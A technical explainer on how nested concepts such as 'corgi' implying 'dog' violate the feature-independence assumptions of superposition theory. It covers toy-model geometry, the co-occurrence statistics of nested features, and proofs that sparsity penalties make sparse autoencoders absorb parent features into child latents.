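# Hierarchical and Nested Concepts as Violations of Feature Independence

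## Feature independence and how nested concepts break it

Concepts are hierarchical when one implies another. A corgi is a dog, a dog is an animal, and the token "short" starts with S. (Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Such concepts cause trouble in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network through the numbers it computes internally. Researchers describe those numbers as combinations of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Much of their theory assumes that features occur independently, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change how likely another is to be present. Nested concepts violate that assumption badly, because whenever a corgi is present, a dog is too.

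The problem also arises in practice. The usual tools for identifying features can find a unit that seems to detect every word starting with S but does not activate on "short".

### Features, directions and superposition

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction in this space and the arrow is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. Linearity concerns only how the network stores a feature, so the computation that detects dogs in a text, for example, may be arbitrarily complicated.

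In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write the vector for a nested concept such as "corgi" as the sum of the vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. An activation that encodes "corgi" must therefore also encode "dog".

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds to the definition that a single decoder (a procedure that reads feature values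 from the activations) must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose the features in a toy model and can look up their directions. In a trained language model they know neither, so they often estimate both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model, with up to 256 times as many units as the layer had neurons.

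An SAE is itself a small network with one hidden layer, whose units go by the name of latents. Each latent has two directions. The encoder direction decides when the latent fires: the SAE measures how far the activation vector a extends along it, adds a bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder direction is what the latent contributes when it does fire. In symbols,

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

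â = W_dec f + b_dec

where f lists the latents' activations, â is the reconstruction of a, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. The two directions of a latent need not agree, so a latent can fire on one set of inputs while its decoder direction stands for something broader or narrower.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sparsity cost)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents would reproduce the same activation equally well. Bricken and colleagues point out that a long list of feature values can be recovered from a shorter list of activations only if most of the values are zero, so they look for a dictionary that explains each input with few active latents.

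There are two common ways to enforce this. An L1 penalty adds the summed size of the latents' activations, multiplied by λ, to the training loss. A TopK SAE keeps the K most active latents on each input and zeroes the rest, which caps L0, the average number of active latents per input, at K. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch instead, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A Matryoshka SAE also requires the first latents in the list to reconstruct the input on their own, at several nested sizes. L1 and TopK both limit activity, since each active latent increases the penalty in an L1 SAE and takes up one of the K places in a TopK SAE.

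The loss has no term for the features, so an SAE is useful to the extent that the dictionary with the lowest loss has a separate latent for each feature. Whether it does depends on how the features occur together.

### Rare features and independent features

Sparsity and independence are two assumptions about features that often appear together. Sparsity means that each feature is rare. Independence means that the probability of two features occurring together equals the product of their separate probabilities.

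An example from Shi and colleagues uses both. It stores two features in a single dimension, pointing opposite ways, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise. A positive h indicates feature 1 and a negative h indicates feature 2. The readout is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and it reports neither. If the features occur independently, each with probability p, this happens with probability p², or one input in 400 at p = 0.05. Using the whole dimension for feature 1 and ignoring feature 2 would produce an error on one input in 20.

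Now suppose that feature 2 implies feature 1, as "corgi" implies "dog". Feature 2 then never appears without feature 1, so the two cancel on every input that contains feature 2, and the readout always misses feature 2, no matter how rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues list sparsity among the major assumptions behind their synthetic data, arguing that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image do not contain a dog head. They do not list independence, but their sampling procedure assumes it by setting each feature to zero with probability S regardless of the others. With independent features, the expected loss becomes a sum over the number of active features, with binomial weights. As S approaches 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate this sum. Interference does little harm on those inputs, so sparsity allows superposition with little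 added loss. A nested feature never occurs on such an input, because at least one other feature is always active with it.

The same paper says superposition in real networks is almost certainly non-uniform, and its experiments include two kinds of dependence: sets of features that switch on and off together, and sets in which only one feature can be active at a time. Nesting is a different, one-way dependence, in which "corgi" implies "dog" but not the reverse. Later work has been slow to move beyond independent features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) still describes superposition as studied mostly with sparse, uncorrelated features, and argues that realistic features do not fit this description.

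A weaker assumption than independence is sometimes enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a sparse dictionary with too few latents for all the features still recovers the most frequent ones, given suitable sparsity and a well-behaved distribution. Their main condition on how features co-occur is that, for some fixed ρ > 0 and every pair of features i and j, j is absent with probability at least ρ when i is present. This allows strong correlation. For example, two features that each occur 90% of the time when the other is present satisfy the condition with ρ = 0.1. The features "corgi" and "dog" don't satisfy it for any ρ > 0, because "dog" is never absent when "corgi" is present.

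Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate, weaker theorem for nested features. The dictionary still recovers when each frequent feature is active, but the directions are no longer unique. Subtracting some of the "dog" direction from the "corgi" direction and raising the activation of "dog" to compensate gives exactly the same vectors.

### Parents, children and siblings

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent of another, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the same relation in terms of sets, with the inputs containing the child forming a subset of those containing the parent.

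Siblings are children of the same parent, as corgi, greyhound and shih tzu are children of dog. Exclusive siblings never occur together. Whether siblings are exclusive depends partly on what counts as one input. A token has only one first letter, so "starts with S" and "starts with T" exclude each other, but a paragraph can discuss both corgis and greyhounds. A child can also have children of its own. One lineage that Peng and colleagues extracted from a large dictionary runs from food to potatoes to hash browns.

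A tree of features can serve as a recipe for generating data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations, use a forest of such trees. Stripped of extras, their procedure goes as follows:

1. Decide at random, for each feature, whether it would fire.
2. Switch off every child whose parent is off.
3. Where several exclusive siblings would still fire, keep one at random and switch off the rest.
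4. Give each surviving feature a strength, and add up the feature directions scaled by those strengths.

The second step lowers the children's rates. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the first step independently selects a child on 5%, the child remains on only 1.25%. For the child to appear on 5% of inputs, the first step has to select it with probability 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct their base rates for this and for the losses to exclusivity. A grandchild with the same conditional probability would appear on 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1% of inputs. Features therefore get rarer further down the tree, and none is independent of its ancestors.

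### What pairwise correlations hide

Suppose a parent concept occurs with probability 0.25 and a child concept with probability 0.05, the rates used in a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues. If the two were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. But a nested child occurs only when its parent does, so they occur together with probability 0.05, four times as often.

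The correlation between two features that are either present or absent is

(P(both) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) · P(B)(1 − P(B)))

For the nested pair, the correlation is 0.0375 / 0.0944, or about 0.40. The relation has no exceptions, but the two rates don't allow a higher correlation. This maximum falls as the child gets rarer. With the same parent, a child that occurs on one input in a thousand has a correlation of only 0.055, though the child still always implies the parent.

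Siblings are harder to spot. Give the parent two children at 0.05 each, so that each has probability 0.2 once the parent is present. How they correlate depends on how the process draws them:

| Pair | P(both) | Correlation over all inputs | Correlation when the parent is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and an independent feature at 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0 | undefined |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 0.40 | undefined |
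| Exclusive siblings | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Siblings drawn independently given the parent | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Siblings that partly avoid each other | 0.0025 | 0 | −0.19 |

(The undefined entries arise because the parent does not vary among inputs that all contain it.)

Exclusive siblings never occur together, yet their correlation over all inputs is a negligible −0.05 because two effects nearly cancel. Both siblings need the parent, which contributes +0.0075 to their covariance, the numerator of the correlation. Given the parent, each rules out the other, which contributes −0.01 and leaves a total of −0.0025. Among inputs that contain the parent, the first effect disappears and the correlation is −0.25. A correlation matrix over all inputs is even less useful for recovering the tree in the last row of the table, where the siblings are uncorrelated overall but negatively correlated when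 the parent is present.

The converse error is also possible. Two features that each occur with probability 0.05 and coincide on about 43% of their occurrences also have a correlation of 0.40, even though neither feature implies the other.

An obvious remedy is to use conditional probabilities and call A a parent of B if A is present whenever B is. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this criterion activation coverage and argues that it is necessary but insufficient. The main problem is very frequent features. A feature present on 99% of inputs is also present for 99% of the occurrences of any feature independent of it, so with even a little tolerance for noise it would count as a parent of all of them. One would at least have to compare the conditional probability with the candidate parent's overall rate, and even then one could not distinguish a kind of dog from something that merely never appears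 without a dog.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Nested features cause errors in SAEs that go by three names. The names describe different relations between latents and features, but authors do not always use them consistently.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller dictionary. For example, separate latents for corgis, greyhounds and shih tzus might replace a "dog" latent. This can be harmless. In one dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and both were easy to identify.

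In feature absorption, the parent latent does not fire on some of its children, whose own latents carry the parent direction instead. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", and the decoder direction of the "short" latent contains the missing "starts with S" component. The reconstruction can stay perfect while the SAE incurs a sparsity penalty for one active latent instead of two. Absorption is partial if the parent latent still fires on the child, but more weakly than it should. Absorption is more misleading than splitting because the parent latent still exists and looks right on most of its examples.

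Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, to describe a parent such as "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapsing into one shared direction. "Parent-only coding" fits that case better, because the children no longer have their own latents. In absorption proper, every child keeps its latent and the parent's latent loses some of its inputs.

In feature hedging, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. For example, a dictionary with room for "dog" but not "corgi" may learn a "dog" latent that includes part of the "corgi" feature. Hedging requires the features to be correlated, but they need not be nested. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) attribute hedging to the reconstruction term of the loss and absorption to the sparsity term. They also find that hedging gets worse as the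 dictionary narrows, while absorption gets worse as it widens.

All three terms presuppose a correct list of the features the network represents. The researcher writes that list for a toy model, but it is unknown for a language model. Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary with a merged latent would describe the network accurately.

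## How small networks pack exclusive and co-occurring features

Toy networks are the easiest place to see whether a network keeps two correlated features apart or merges them. A researcher trains a network with fewer dimensions than features, then reads each feature's direction off the weights. Elhage and colleagues began this line of work, and several later experiments reuse their network.

The network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then rebuilds x from h:

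h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ. The network uses the same direction to store the feature and to read it back, so the readout of feature i before the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features j and is the interference. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. The ReLU matters a great deal here. Without it, the best the network can do is keep the data's principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), and with independent features it never pays to store more of them than there are dimensions.

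### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

In the basic experiments, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues make a set of features correlated by using a single draw to decide whether all of them are zero. If they are not, each gets its own random strength. They give the example of an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. They make a set anticorrelated by switching the whole set off with probability S and otherwise turning on one randomly chosen member.

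Correlated and anticorrelated sets are both close to nested, though neither has the one-way implication from "corgi" to "dog". In a correlated set, every feature implies every other. An anticorrelated set consists of mutually exclusive siblings whose parent concept is not among the features.

| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Members of a pair at right angles |
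| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Members of a pair in opposite directions |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | A hexagon, with members of a pair side by side |
| Two correlated sets of three | 3 | An octahedron, with opposite corners from different sets |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Nearly orthogonal directions within each set |

In the last run, the network stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, so it has plenty of superposition overall, but there is almost none among the ten features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. They suggest that if real networks have it too, one could analyse the activations from a narrow class of inputs as if superposition did not exist.

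When there isn't room for right angles, the network arranges the three pairs in a hexagon, with features that occur together next to each other, so that each adds to the other's readout instead of cancelling it. Six independent features do not form a hexagon in this network. With even less room, the pairs merge. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the pairs occur and found that all six features keep separate directions as long as each pair is on for at most about 5% of inputs. Between 5% and 15%, one pair collapses onto a single direction; between 15% and 20%, two pairs do; and from about 25%, all three do. A collapsed pair a and b leaves only the combination (a + b)/√2, which preserves the pair's presence and approximate strength but not the difference between a and b.

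A network can also merge features only temporarily. In the run with two sets of three features, training first produces a solution close to principal components and later separates the features. Elhage and colleagues cite earlier work on hierarchical sets of features, in which networks similarly split their embedding vectors during training.

### Why exclusive features can share a dimension

A small network can store two features in opposite directions along one dimension, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the features are exclusive, this recovers both exactly. When only the first feature occurs, with strength 0.8, h is 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and 0, because the ReLU turns −0.8 into 0. If both features occur, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the readouts are 0.3 and 0, each 0.5 too low.

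The table gives the expected loss for this layout and two alternatives, calculated for strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, equal importance, unit-length directions and no bias. In the last row, the child has rate q, and the dropped feature is the child.

| Pair of features | Opposite directions | Keep one, drop the other | Merge into (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, each at rate p | 0 | p/3 | p/3 |
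| Independent, each at rate p | p²/3 | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always together, at rate p | p/3 | p/3 | p/12 |
| Parent at rate p, child at rate q | q/3 | q/3 | p/6 − q/12 |

The first three rows match what the trained networks do. Representing two features in opposite directions adds no loss if they are exclusive, and little loss if they are independent and rare. For features that always occur together, merging them gives the lowest loss.

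The last row applies to nested concepts. Storing a child opposite its parent is no better than leaving the child out. With a parent active on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%, both options give a loss of 0.0167. Merging the two equally is worse, at 0.0375, because the parent usually occurs without the child. The first principal component, which is the parent's direction tilted about 10 degrees towards the child's, is slightly better than all of these, at 0.0144. So if a network has only one dimension for the pair, training should favor representing the parent with a small contribution from the child.

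A small network can represent "dog", "corgi" and "greyhound" in two dimensions by putting "dog" on one axis and the two breeds at opposite ends of the other. "Dog" needs its own axis because it occurs with each breed, but the breeds can share one if they never occur together. An input with "dog" at 0.9 and "corgi" at 0.6 gives h = (0.9, 0.6), which reads back as 0.9 for "dog", 0.6 for "corgi" and 0 for "greyhound". The network rebuilds all three features exactly as long as no input contains both breeds.

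Larger families of exclusive siblings can also share dimensions. Their k directions can point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three siblings and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex takes up k − 1 dimensions, and any two of its unit-length directions have the dot product −1/(k − 1). When one sibling is present with strength x, its own readout is x and every other readout is −x/(k − 1), which the ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues derive the simplex by starting from k orthogonal directions and removing one combination, the one in which all k features are equally present. Exclusive siblings never produce that combination. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement in some sense the minimal possible superposition.

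A simplex needs k − 1 dimensions for k siblings, so it saves only one. Grouping the siblings into opposite pairs on orthogonal axes also reconstructs them exactly but needs only k/2 dimensions, so eight siblings take four dimensions instead of seven. Without a bias, no arrangement can use fewer, because exact reconstruction requires that no two directions form an acute angle, and d dimensions have room for at most 2d such directions. Exclusivity by itself therefore doesn't predict a simplex. Researchers have also reported polytopes for categories in language models, but Prieto and colleagues note that these differ from the regular polytopes of the toy networks.

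A negative bias allows far tighter packing if the features are binary (either fully present or absent). For example, 12 exclusive features can be spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, each with a squared length of 7.46 and a bias of −6.46. The output for the feature that is present is 7.46 − 6.46 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are 7.46 × 0.866 − 6.46 = 0, and the rest are negative. With longer vectors and a more negative bias, any number of exclusive binary features fits into two dimensions. This doesn't work for features that vary in degree, because a feature at half strength would give 3.73 − 6.46, which is negative, and would disappear.

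### Simultaneous and alternating interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of interference that correspond to the difference between exclusive and co-occurring features. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the other is absent, and the network has to distinguish which is present. When both are present, simultaneous interference occurs, and the network has to identify both without mistaking their overlap for a stronger version of either.

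Suppose two features, A and B, each have strength 1, and their unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.3. The readout of A is 1 when A occurs alone, 0.3 when B occurs alone and 1.3 when both occur. Any threshold between 0.3 and 1 is enough to detect A if the two never occur together. Co-occurring features are harder because the network has to treat 1 and 1.3 alike while still mapping 0.3 to zero, which the usual activation functions do poorly, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

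If two features are independent and each is present with probability p, alternating interference (exactly one present) occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), and simultaneous interference (both present) occurs with probability p². For small p, the first probability is roughly linear in p, and the benefit of storing a feature is also linear in p. As features become rarer, the benefit and the alternating interference therefore shrink at about the same rate, while the simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether superposition is worthwhile.

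This reasoning fails for nested features, because the simultaneous interference between parent and child is linear in the child's rate, as is the benefit of storing the child. Exclusive siblings have no simultaneous interference, whatever their rates. A theory that assumes independence therefore underestimates simultaneous interference when a child shares its parent's dimension and overestimates it when two exclusive siblings share one.

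Gurnee and colleagues looked for the favourable case in real language models by studying n-grams, short runs of tokens such as "social security". Only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given token, so n-gram features exclude one another, and they are also binary. The researchers trained classifiers that read only a few neurons to recognise 21 compound words in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from either of its words in other contexts. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for large numbers of unrelated n-grams. Adding the activations of three such neurons from one layer was enough to separate "social security" almost completely from every other token combination the researchers observed.

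They also found large input weights combined with large negative biases in the early layers, which tight packing of binary features requires. This is good evidence that language models pack n-grams into shared neurons, but weaker evidence that exclusivity is the reason, because n-grams are also rare and binary, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three properties.

For contrast, Gurnee and colleagues also examined context features such as "this text is in French". These stay active for a whole passage while narrower features come and go, much as a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. The researchers expected context features to be harder to store in superposition, and they found neurons that seem to respond to a single context, though they stress that it is difficult to prove a neuron responds to nothing else.

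### Bag-of-words superposition

Features that always or never occur together are extreme cases. Prieto and colleagues instead took co-occurrences from real text. They cut WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words and prepositions, appeared in each chunk. Each word is then a binary feature with a known identity, and the features are correlated as they are in ordinary writing. They trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million of these chunks, a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition.

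Their main finding is that interference can help. In the simplest example, two features are always equal, and both are stored along one direction with weight 1/√2. The readout of the first feature is half its own value plus half the other's, which adds up to the correct value because the two are equal. The other feature's contribution is interference, and without it the readout would be half the correct value.

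The general version holds for a network without a ReLU. If the data lie in a subspace of no more than m dimensions, a network with m dimensions can learn the projection onto that subspace, and the interference on feature i is then

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

The correlated features supply the part of the readout that the feature's own weight leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Real text fits only approximately into a small subspace, so some error remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

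The two strategies need very different amounts of weight. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each of its d features needs a direction of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to about d. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 for the ReLU strategy and 1,000 for the projection. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the size of the weights, therefore favours the projection, particularly when m is far below d. This argument compares two idealised solutions and can't be used to predict which of them training will reach. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a full explanation of when each mechanism dominates.

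In a small synthetic experiment, the way a network arranges features depends on how many dimensions it has. The 12 features stand for the months, and neighbouring months tend to occur together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranges the months in a circle, as a network without a ReLU does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it stores months that are half a year apart as pairs pointing in opposite directions, which takes one dimension per pair. With 12, it gives each month its own orthogonal direction. The pairing makes sense because months half a year apart are nearly exclusive. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list for their synthetic data, two such months coincide on roughly 0.5% of inputs, whereas independent features with the same rates would coincide on about 13%.

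The word data also show this pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word directions form clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters fade as the number of dimensions rises to 800, but return with weight decay. At 200 dimensions, the cluster of science words contains smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, which looks a lot like a hierarchy. Co-occurrence alone is enough to produce this structure, since the network has no other information about what the words mean.

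The month names form a circle in the word network too, and "Christmas" lies near the months it occurs with. "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", but in a chunk that mentions every month, the contributions nearly cancel. "Beatles" depends even more on context, and the network barely reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation chunks that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words interfere constructively, bringing the readout closer to the correct value. When those words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias filter out their interference.

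Whether correlated features get orthogonal or neighbouring directions depends mostly on how much room the network has. Elhage and colleagues found orthogonal directions where there was room and neighbouring ones where there was not, and the months studied by Prieto and colleagues also become orthogonal once the network is large enough. Prieto and colleagues add that placing many mutually correlated features close together can be an efficient code in its own right, and that weight decay preserves this arrangement at network sizes where it would otherwise fade.

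### Whether separate networks agree

If the features' statistics determine the geometry, networks trained from different random starting points should arrive at the same one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a slightly different network, which has no ReLU and is trained to name the class with the most evidence instead of rebuilding its input. They trained ten models on each kind of data and compared them in pairs. Each pair's score is the correlation between the two models' lists of cosines between class directions, so a score of 1 means both models have the same pattern of angles.

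In the paired condition, the inputs for one class switch on with those for another. In the global condition, the classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to be active together.

| Input statistics | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

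With uncorrelated inputs, swapping the directions of two classes leaves the expected loss unchanged, so the assignment of classes to directions is random. Correlations give some assignments a lower expected loss than others. Pairing fixes little beyond the angle within each pair. If every class has one partner, that settles 3 of the 15 angles among 6 classes but only 45 of the 4,005 among 90, which probably explains much of the drop in agreement from 0.47 to 0.25. The ring constrains every angle, and agreement stays high at all three sizes.

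Stevinson and colleagues crafted small input changes to fool one model and tried them on another, using 7 classes in 2 dimensions. The changes fooled the second model 5% of the time with uncorrelated data and 98% of the time with global correlations. A tree also constrains many pairs of features at once, so one would expect nested concepts to produce agreement between models too. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because none of its three conditions contains a tree.

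### What the toy networks leave out

The hand-built data in these experiments contain features that are exclusive, that always occur together, or that are correlated around a ring. None of them isolates a child feature that always implies its parent while the parent often occurs alone. The conclusions above about nesting come from arithmetic on the same network, under simplifying assumptions about strengths and biases. Real text surely contains near-implications between words, but Prieto and colleagues don't separate them from other correlations.

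The task is also unusually simple. Most of these networks have to reproduce every feature they receive, whereas a language model has to predict text and can discard a feature that doesn't help or compute a new one later. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry is at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks.

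One also cannot safely infer the statistics of the training data from a shape found in a real network. Prieto and colleagues give two counterexamples: a network that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, and another that learned which of two American cities lies further north or east. No input pair appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to learn from. The first network's embeddings still contained circles, and the second's contained a map. They explain that these networks store quantities the task requires (a sine and a cosine, or two coordinates). When they replaced everything outside those quantities, over 90% of the dimensions, with its average, the city network still answered 93% of questions correctly, down from 98%.

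A feature's position near related features also doesn't guarantee that the network has stored it. In the word networks, even badly reconstructed words lie in the right semantic cluster. Similarly, a rare child concept in a language model could lie close to related concepts even if no readout can recover it reliably.

### When a dictionary reads the packed features

So far interference has been a matter of angles and statistics together, but researchers often measure it in SAEs by the angles alone. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes both. Their effective interference between two latents i and j is

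Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × P(both active) × E[zᵢzⱼ | both active]

where d is a latent's decoder direction and z its activation. Two latents that never fire together have zero effective interference, even if their directions are exact opposites. Take directions with a dot product of 0.3, firing rates of 0.25 and 0.05, and an average product of 1 when both are active. The effective interference is 0.00375 if the latents fire independently, 0.015 if the rarer one fires only alongside the other, and 0 if they exclude each other.

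Costa and Tolooshams also show that a restricted kind of SAE, with no bias and with unit-length directions shared by the encoder and decoder, is driven towards orthogonal directions among latents that fire together, but not across the whole dictionary. These locally orthogonal directions closely resemble the local bases that Elhage and colleagues found in how the network itself stores features. In SAEs trained on a Pythia model, restricted designs selectively reduced overlap among latents that fire together, while freer designs kept some of it.

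The measure depends on when latents fire, which can differ from when features occur. If a "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, it never fires together with the "starts with S" latent on the token "short", so their effective interference there is zero even though both features are present. A low score can therefore mean either that the features exclude each other or that the dictionary has absorbed one into the other.

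A dictionary needs two latents to read a pair of features stored in opposite directions, because latent activations cannot be negative. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained an 8-dimensional version of the network of Elhage and colleagues on 32 independent features, of which it stored 22. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and applied a common test, which counts a feature as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. All 22 stored features passed in a well-trained SAE, yet for 2 of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22.

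Bal attributes some of these failures to opposite pairs. A latent that points along one member of a pair has a cosine of 1 with that member and −1 with the other, so a test that ignores the sign matches the latent to both, even though it fires for only one. In five such pairs, adding or subtracting the latent's direction could steer a feature for which the latent never fired, but switching the latent off had no effect on that feature. Bal also checked 83 hand-written concepts against a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Only 7 had a matching latent, and 1 of those was silent, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

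Bal's inputs contain no hierarchy, but latents can still fail to fire on inputs that contain their feature, which looks like absorption. The difference is that a latent matching a feature only up to sign fires on none of that feature's inputs, whereas an absorbed parent latent fails to fire only on inputs with particular child features.

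## Proofs that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

When features are nested, absorption can lower the loss, so it isn't necessarily a failure of training. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two features and two latents.

### The proof for one parent and one child

Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's. These are orthogonal unit vectors, each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs, and the SAE has no biases. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent direction the child's latent has absorbed.

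| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches its feature. At δ = 1, the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present, and the child latent's decoder supplies the whole parent direction.

Nesting permits three kinds of input:

1. If neither feature is present, both latents are silent and the reconstruction is zero, as it should be.
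2. If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0. The reconstruction is f₁.
3. If both are present, the parent latent fires at (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the sparsity term can favour one value over another. The summed activations are 1 when the parent occurs alone and 2 − δ when both features occur. If these inputs have probabilities p₁₀ and p₁₁, the average L1 cost is

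p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

If the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, then p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, and the sparsity term falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. Any positive penalty λ makes full absorption the best choice in this family, because absorption reduces the sparsity term without adding reconstruction error.

### Changing the assumptions

Part of that reduction comes from the child's decoder direction growing from length 1 to √2 as δ rises. A longer decoder direction lets a latent contribute the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller activation. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The child latent must then fire at √(1 + δ²), and the penalty on child inputs becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This still falls continuously, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, but the reduction is only 59% as large.

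| δ | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit-length decoders | Average number of active latents (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The directions don't have to be orthogonal either. If their cosine is c, suitable encoder directions can recover the two features exactly, and the unit-length cost on child inputs is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ² + 2cδ). This cost falls as δ rises from 0 to 1 for any c strictly between −1 and 1, though by less when the directions are more similar. At c = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.73.

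An L0 penalty, by contrast, rewards only full absorption (δ = 1), because the parent latent counts as active however weakly it fires. A TopK SAE can still have a gradual incentive to absorb. With K = 1, it keeps only the child latent on a child input, leaving an error of (1 − δ)², which shrinks as δ rises. With K = 2 and no other features present, every δ performs equally well. Real inputs contain many features that compete for the K places, so freeing a place usually helps.

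*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* has a definition of absorption that also ignores the partial kind. By this definition, absorption occurs when

μ(C ∩ θᶜ) > 0

where C is the set of inputs containing the child, θᶜ is the set on which the parent's latent (or group of latents) is silent, and μ is probability. In the two-feature example this probability is 0 for every δ below 1 and jumps to 0.05 at δ = 1. The definition is also broader than the proof in one respect, because it doesn't require another latent to carry the parent direction. A parent latent in a TopK SAE that goes silent on child inputs merely because K other latents outrank it would count as well.

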